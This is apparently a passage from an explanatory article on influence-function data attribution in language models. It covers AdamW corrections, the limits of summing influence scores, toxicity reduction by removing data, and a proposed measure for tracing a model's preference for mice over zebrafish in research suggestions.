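In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a large error in the usual version of this formula, which assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the effects measured by repeating the training with an example left out at one step. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate tested, the new formula's estimates correlated at 0.84 with the measured effects and the old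 formula's at 0.48. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.33 at the lowest learning rate, but only 0.28 and 0.16 at the highest.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training. This is a problem for tracing bias. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its measured stereotypes in the first 6.8% of pretraining, so the estimates would have to follow the effect of that early text through almost the entire run.

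### A bias spread over millions of documents

Influence functions are least suited to a bias with many small sources. If a model learns from a hundred thousand papers to continue "knockout" with "mice", removing one of them changes almost nothing. Chance differences between training runs would hide this effect, so researchers could not check the estimate for a single paper. They would have to add up the influence scores of all the papers and compare the total with the effect of retraining without them.

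Adding up individual scores doesn't reliably estimate the influence of a group of examples. In a model that predicts a mean, removing a share s of the data has 1/(1 − s) times the effect that the summed scores predict. The sum is therefore 10% too low for a tenth of the data and 50% too low for half of it. The error can be larger in a neural network, where several documents may teach the model the same thing.

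Very common associations are also harder to trace, because a model that has learned something thoroughly gains little from another example, and the gradients become small by the end of training. Chang and colleagues found fewer relevant passages for facts with at least 10,000 matching passages than for moderately common ones. They suggest small gradients as one reason, along with flaws in the test data. A strong default would be hard to trace for the same reason.

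Toxic language is the closest case to a diffuse bias. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues of a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

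Coalson and colleagues then scored single tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless outputs. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that researchers can trace a widespread behavior and reduce it, at least in small models. A preference for mice may be harder to trace than toxic language, which contains recognizable words, because the preference would come largely from ordinary, accurate sentences about mouse experiments.

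None of the studies above traces a scientific default to its sources. The existing tools would allow an attempt on an open model. Because the influence formula works for any smooth measure of a model's behavior, researchers could start from the average preference over m unfinished sentences c_i about different research questions:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log P(\text{mice}\mid c_i) - \log P(\text{zebrafish}\mid c_i)\right]$$

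Using −f in place of the query's loss would give a document a positive score if removing it is expected to weaken the preference. Averaging over many questions would reduce the effect of any one question's wording, and subtracting the second term would remove influences that raise the probability of both animals. The researchers could then check whether the top documents shared a feature, such as being mouse methods sections or supplier catalogues. Matlin and colleagues warn that even an understandable pattern is only a hypothesis, because shared vocabulary or a common source can produce the same scores. To test it, the researchers would have to remove every document of that type, including those with low scores, and retrain the model.
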